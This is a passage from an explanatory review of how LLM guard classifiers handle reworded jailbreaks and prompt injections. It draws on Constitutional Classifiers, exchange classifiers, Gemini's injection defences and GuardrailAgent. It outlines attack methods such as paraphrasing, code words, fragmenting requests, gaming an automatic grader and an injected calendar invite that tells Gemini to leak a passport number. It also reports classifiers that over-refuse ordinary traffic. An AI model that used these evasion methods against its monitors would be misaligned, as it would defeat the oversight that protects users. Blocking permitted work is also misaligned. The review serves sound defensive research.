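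Training a guard to score paraphrases consistently doesn't ensure that the scores are right, because the loss contains no correct labels. A guard that gives every version the same wrong score can have a loss of zero. If a guard passes most rewordings of a harmful text and catches only a few, the skew is negative and training pushes it to pass them all. Training lowered Llama Guard 3 8B's scores for "Don't let anyone in" and "Prevent any unauthorized access" to 0.12 and 0.44, so it now labels both unsafe, although neither sounds dangerous. ShieldGemma became far more consistent but still misclassifies half of BeaverTails.

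Pinneri and Louizos also retested the guards on unusual styles, such as pirate talk, that were absent from the training. Flip rates for confidently unsafe responses fell in all six models, from 85% to 27% in the best case. The rates for confidently safe responses rose in three models, including Granite Guardian 8B (18.9% to 26.9%) and Llama Guard 3 8B (6.5% to 10.0%). The great majority of responses are probably safe, so these three models may well have flipped more labels in total than before. Pinneri and Louizos conclude that the gains carry over to new styles. This holds for catching unsafe text, but these three models became more likely to raise false alarms on safe text in an odd style.

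The training takes little compute. It adjusts a small set of added weights and runs on one graphics card. For operators who can't retrain a model, the paper suggests temperature scaling, but this doesn't help against paraphrase at a threshold of 0.5. It divides the log-odds by a positive constant, which never changes their sign, so no score crosses 0.5 and no label changes, as the paper's appendix explains. The paper reports that scaling cut ShieldGemma's flip rate in the ambiguous band from 50% to 3%, but only because responses moved between bands.

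### Labelled rewordings and whole conversations

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, added rewordings to ordinary labelled training. Their "constitution" lists, in plain language, the subjects a classifier should block or allow. A language model writes example prompts and answers for each subject. Further steps translate and paraphrase the examples and put them into known jailbreak formats. Each paraphrase keeps the label of its original, so the classifier learns to label examples correctly as well as consistently. Harmless examples go through similar changes, so an odd style becomes a less useful sign of harm.

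Anthropic then offered people up to $15,000 per report to attack a prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of the 113 reports contained all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model gives.

The most successful reports still relied mainly on two methods. One was paraphrase, in which participants reworded a harmful question to look innocuous. The other was to elicit very long answers, which gained points from the automatic grader because of their length. Sharma and colleagues conclude that participants had mostly beaten the grading rather than the classifiers.

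There is some evidence that rewording a prompt can weaken the attack. Biswas's reworded injections became less effective, and on a random sample of the participants' prompts, even a model with no safety training gave a sufficiently harmful answer only about 16% of the time, probably because many people had reworded the questions until they no longer asked for the forbidden information. Ordinary safety training reduced the rate to 14%, an input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. But if a reworded question obtains half of the forbidden detail, the classifier has still missed something, even if a better answer exists.

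The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, and a classifier that strict should be hard to get past. Sharma and colleagues later expanded the list of permitted subjects, adjusted the thresholds and used a smaller model. With the original forbidden subjects, the new version refused about 1.7% of traffic. A version limited to chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the protected model. In automated tests it blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. No one spent thousands of hours attacking these later versions, so the human red-team result applies only to the prototype.

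A classifier that reads only the answer can miss harmful content written in code words, because it hasn't read the prompt that defined them. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could exploit this, for example by telling the model to call sensitive chemicals food flavourings. Their exchange classifier reads the answer together with the prompt, which should also help against paraphrase. A question about what a baker does before opening time may look innocent, but a full bread recipe in the reply reveals that the user was asking for one.

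| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Red-team queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Classifier cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

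A high-risk jailbreak here is one that answers more than five of eight target questions in enough detail. The exchange classifier's rate is less than half that of the older design, but the counts are tiny. If the two designs were equally robust, the exchange classifier would do at least this well by luck about one time in four. The three newer systems together had 8 jailbreaks in 993,000 queries. If they were only as robust as the older design, they would do at least that well by luck about one time in twenty. The questions and payments also changed between rounds. Experts outside the bounty programme used automated tools and a lot of effort to find jailbreaks that worked across the target questions for the third system.

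The evidence on compute is stronger. The last system runs a probe on all traffic and sends only 5.5% of it to the classifier, so it uses about a fortieth as much compute as a single exchange classifier. But the probe flagged more harmless science questions than the external classifiers did. The older design refused 0.073% of traffic here, far below the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, so most of the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% didn't come from reading the whole exchange.

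None of these experiments tests paraphrase alone. The attacks that got past the older design often split a request into fragments and disguised the answer, which made the protected model perform worse. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one such attack and to 49% under another. A plain rewording should reduce accuracy less, provided it still asks for the same thing.

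### Hiding the attacker's text from the classifier

Giving a classifier more context can make it more vulnerable to redirection, because the extra text may contain instructions aimed at it. An alternative is to keep untrusted text away from the classifier altogether.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, compared both approaches at Google DeepMind. In their test, a user asks Gemini 2.0 to summarise a calendar invitation that contains an instruction to pass the user's passport number to the attacker. They used three automated search methods to look for wordings that worked. Without a defence, the best wording succeeded every time.

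Both classifiers are language models that run after Gemini responds, so they check a proposed action as well as an input. The retrieved-data classifier receives the invitation and Gemini's response, and checks whether Gemini is following instructions from the invitation. The user-instruction classifier receives the user's request and the response, but never the invitation, and checks whether the action makes sense for that request. For example, a user who asked for a summary has no reason to want a passport number written into the calendar event, whatever the invitation said.

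The table gives the highest success rate among the three search methods, first with wordings optimised against undefended Gemini and then with wordings optimised against the defence.

| Defence | Attacks on undefended Gemini, reused | Attacks adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|
| User-instruction classifier | 0.4% | 3.0% |
| Warning at the end of Gemini's prompt | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Gemini judges whether an injection occurred | 44.2% | 66.2% |
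| Retrieved-data classifier | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| Another model paraphrases the invitation | 77.4% | 95.2% |

The user-instruction classifier did best in both columns. The retrieved-data classifier appeared safer when attackers adapted to it, but they can still use the older wording, which worked 68.2% of the time, so that higher figure is the fairer estimate of the risk. Shi and colleagues suspect that adapted attacks do worse in such cases because the defended system gives the search too little useful feedback. They also point out that text in the retrieved data could manipulate this classifier, though the results don't show how many of its failures came from manipulation rather than ordinary misses.

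The last row of the table shows paraphrase used as a defence. Rewording the invitation before Gemini reads it disrupts attacks that depend on odd token strings, and the adapted version of one such attack succeeded only 4.8% of the time. But a plainly worded instruction survives rewording, just as a harmful request does when an attacker rewords it.

The main gap in the evidence is on false alarms. In an earlier test on Gemini 1.5, a retrieved-data classifier flagged 82% of harmless cases with the Flash model and 31% with Pro. The harmless cases were spam emails and the classifier was ShieldGemma, a guard for harmful content, which probably explains much of these high rates. The researchers didn't measure false alarms for the user-instruction classifier, which could well block legitimate actions that only make sense to someone who has read the document.

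It also fails when the attacker wants something close to what the user wants. If a user asks an assistant to forward work emails to another account, an injection can change the address, and forwarding still looks like the right action. The proposed action may also contain text that redirects the classifier, although the attacker then has to manipulate two models in turn. When the user is the attacker, hiding the document doesn't help because the attack is in the user's request.

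### Adding a second check

An operator can also combine imperfect checks. The chance that an attack gets past two of them is

P(passes both) = P(passes the first) × P(passes the second, given that it passed the first)

If two checks each miss 10% of attacks independently, 1% of attacks get past both. Real checks tend to miss some of the same attacks, so the true figure is usually higher.

In the synonym test in *GuardrailAgent*, the similarity check let through 232 of the 1,440 reworded jailbreaks (16.1%). A language model then compared those 232 with descriptions of known attack strategies and let through 48 (3.3% of the total), of which 20 (1.4% of the total) succeeded.

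The second check caught 79% of the prompts that reached it, but none of them had been designed to evade it. The rewording program stopped as soon as a prompt fell below the similarity threshold, without running the second check. An attacker who can tell whether the whole system blocked a prompt would keep rewording until one got through both checks. The 1.4% therefore applies only to attacks on the similarity check, and the system's failure rate could be much higher against an attacker who adapts to the whole system.

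*GuardrailAgent* also tests redirection by adding five standard types of injected instruction to jailbreak prompts, to try to make the language model report that it was uncertain. No type did so reliably. Combining them still lowered the detection rate from 93.1% to 85.9%, roughly doubling the misses. The paper attributes this to the extra text making the prompts look less like known attacks. Whatever the cause, an operator would have failed to catch the additional prompts, though some may no longer have worked as jailbreaks.

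Checking the answers as well as the inputs added little. Among jailbreaks that had drawn an unsafe answer from the target model, the input checks missed 13.7%, and adding the output check lowered the miss rate to 11.5%.

All this makes the system slow. The input checks take 6.8 seconds on average and the output check takes another 3.6, while a small encoder needs less than a tenth of a second. Together, the checks cost about $0.009 per request. The false-alarm rate is 1.6%. If one request in a thousand is a jailbreak, that amounts to about 17 false alarms for each jailbreak caught. Some false alarms come from the stored prompts, which the system collects automatically from public datasets. One harmless request for a day's itinerary in Rome matched a stored "jailbreak" that was only a travel-planning prompt.

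### Sending uncertain cases to a person

Many systems block inputs with high scores, pass those with low scores and send the rest to a human or a slower model. This second check helps with an attack that avoids the block only if its score falls in the middle range. Suppose an operator blocks anything at 0.5 or above and has people review scores from 0.2 to 0.5. A reworded request that scores 0.45 goes to a reviewer, but one that scores 0.002 passes without review.

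The attacks that detectors missed in *Confidently Wrong* mostly scored close to zero, and a review band wide enough to include them would also include a large share of the harmless documents. The attacks that the two larger detectors missed also succeeded against two small target models 38% to 44% of the time, about as often as the attacks those detectors caught.

An audit of the scores may not reveal the problem. Calibration error measures how far scores differ from the actual share of attacks among inputs with those scores. On a set of 60 injections with harmful content and 778 harmless documents, the larger Prompt Guard 2 had an overall calibration error of 0.062, which looks low. On the 60 attacks alone, the error was 0.907. Attacks made up only 7% of the set, so an error that large on them adds only about 0.065 to the total. If one input in a thousand were an attack, the same error would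 add less than 0.001.

Operators can select prompts for review without relying on the classifier's score. Random sampling is unbiased but inefficient. In the first section's example, about 99,000 prompts passed the classifier, including 70 reworded attacks, so a reviewer who read 1,000 of those prompts at random would find fewer than one attack on average. Disagreement between two classifiers may be a better guide. Cunningham and colleagues found that two external classifiers' scores agreed more closely with each other than their probe's scores did with an external classifier's, and that combining the probe with a classifier caught more attacks than either did alone. For an agent, the operator could also require confirmation before any action with serious consequences, such as sending private data to a new address, even when the score is low.

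### False alarms in current products

Developers can also accept more false alarms to catch reworded attacks. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of harmless or low-risk requests that its classifiers block in addition to the requests they are meant to stop. With this margin, a harmful request that scores somewhat lower after rewording may still be blocked. Anthropic made the margin larger for Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, than for earlier models.

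When a Fable 5 safeguard triggers, the system often passes the request to a weaker model instead of refusing it, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. Some users may be affected much more than that average suggests. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% in independent testing affected by the safeguards. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 answered itself and 17.6% for tasks the safeguards diverted. The combined pass rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks.

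Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports that an update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. That is a large improvement for users, as long as the classifiers don't miss more attacks as a result. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 describes a wider margin for cybersecurity because the model is more capable there. It reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, although the safeguards still trigger more readily than those of Opus 5. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

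OpenAI also uses several layers of defence. It trains its models to refuse, runs separate safety classifiers, and checks for abuse offline afterwards. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that use the model's activations to detect cyber abuse.

### Testing a defence properly

A test that uses reworded attacks should confirm that they are still attacks. People or a validated judge can check that the meaning is the same, and running the new version on a model with no classifier shows whether it still works. Most of the prompts from Anthropic's red-team exercise failed even on a model without safeguards, so without the second check they would have made the classifiers look worse than they were.

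The tester should fix the threshold before running the attacks, using harmless data that isn't in the test. Sharma and colleagues set limits on false alarms, but within those limits they chose the thresholds that caught the most attempts in their jailbreak dataset. This may have slightly inflated the 95% figure.

Harmless test prompts should include some that resemble the attacks, such as innocent questions in indirect wording and documents that use words like "ignore" for ordinary reasons. The harmless set in *GuardrailAgent* includes some role-play prompts, which is sensible because many jailbreaks use role-play. But a language model wrote the whole set, and the rest is plain requests, such as an email asking for a homework extension. The false-alarm rate on such prompts is weak evidence of the rate for users who ask about chemistry or security for work.

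The tester should attack the complete defence, allow the attacker to adapt, and report the number of attempts. In the Gemini study, attacks adapted to the defence did at least as well as reused ones in 16 of 24 combinations of defence and search method, and worse in the other eight, so testing only one kind would have made some defences look stronger than they were. One defence put examples of injections in Gemini's prompt as a warning. The best reused attack succeeded against it 67.6% of the time, and the best adapted attack, found after a search of 1,620 queries, succeeded 98.4% of the time.
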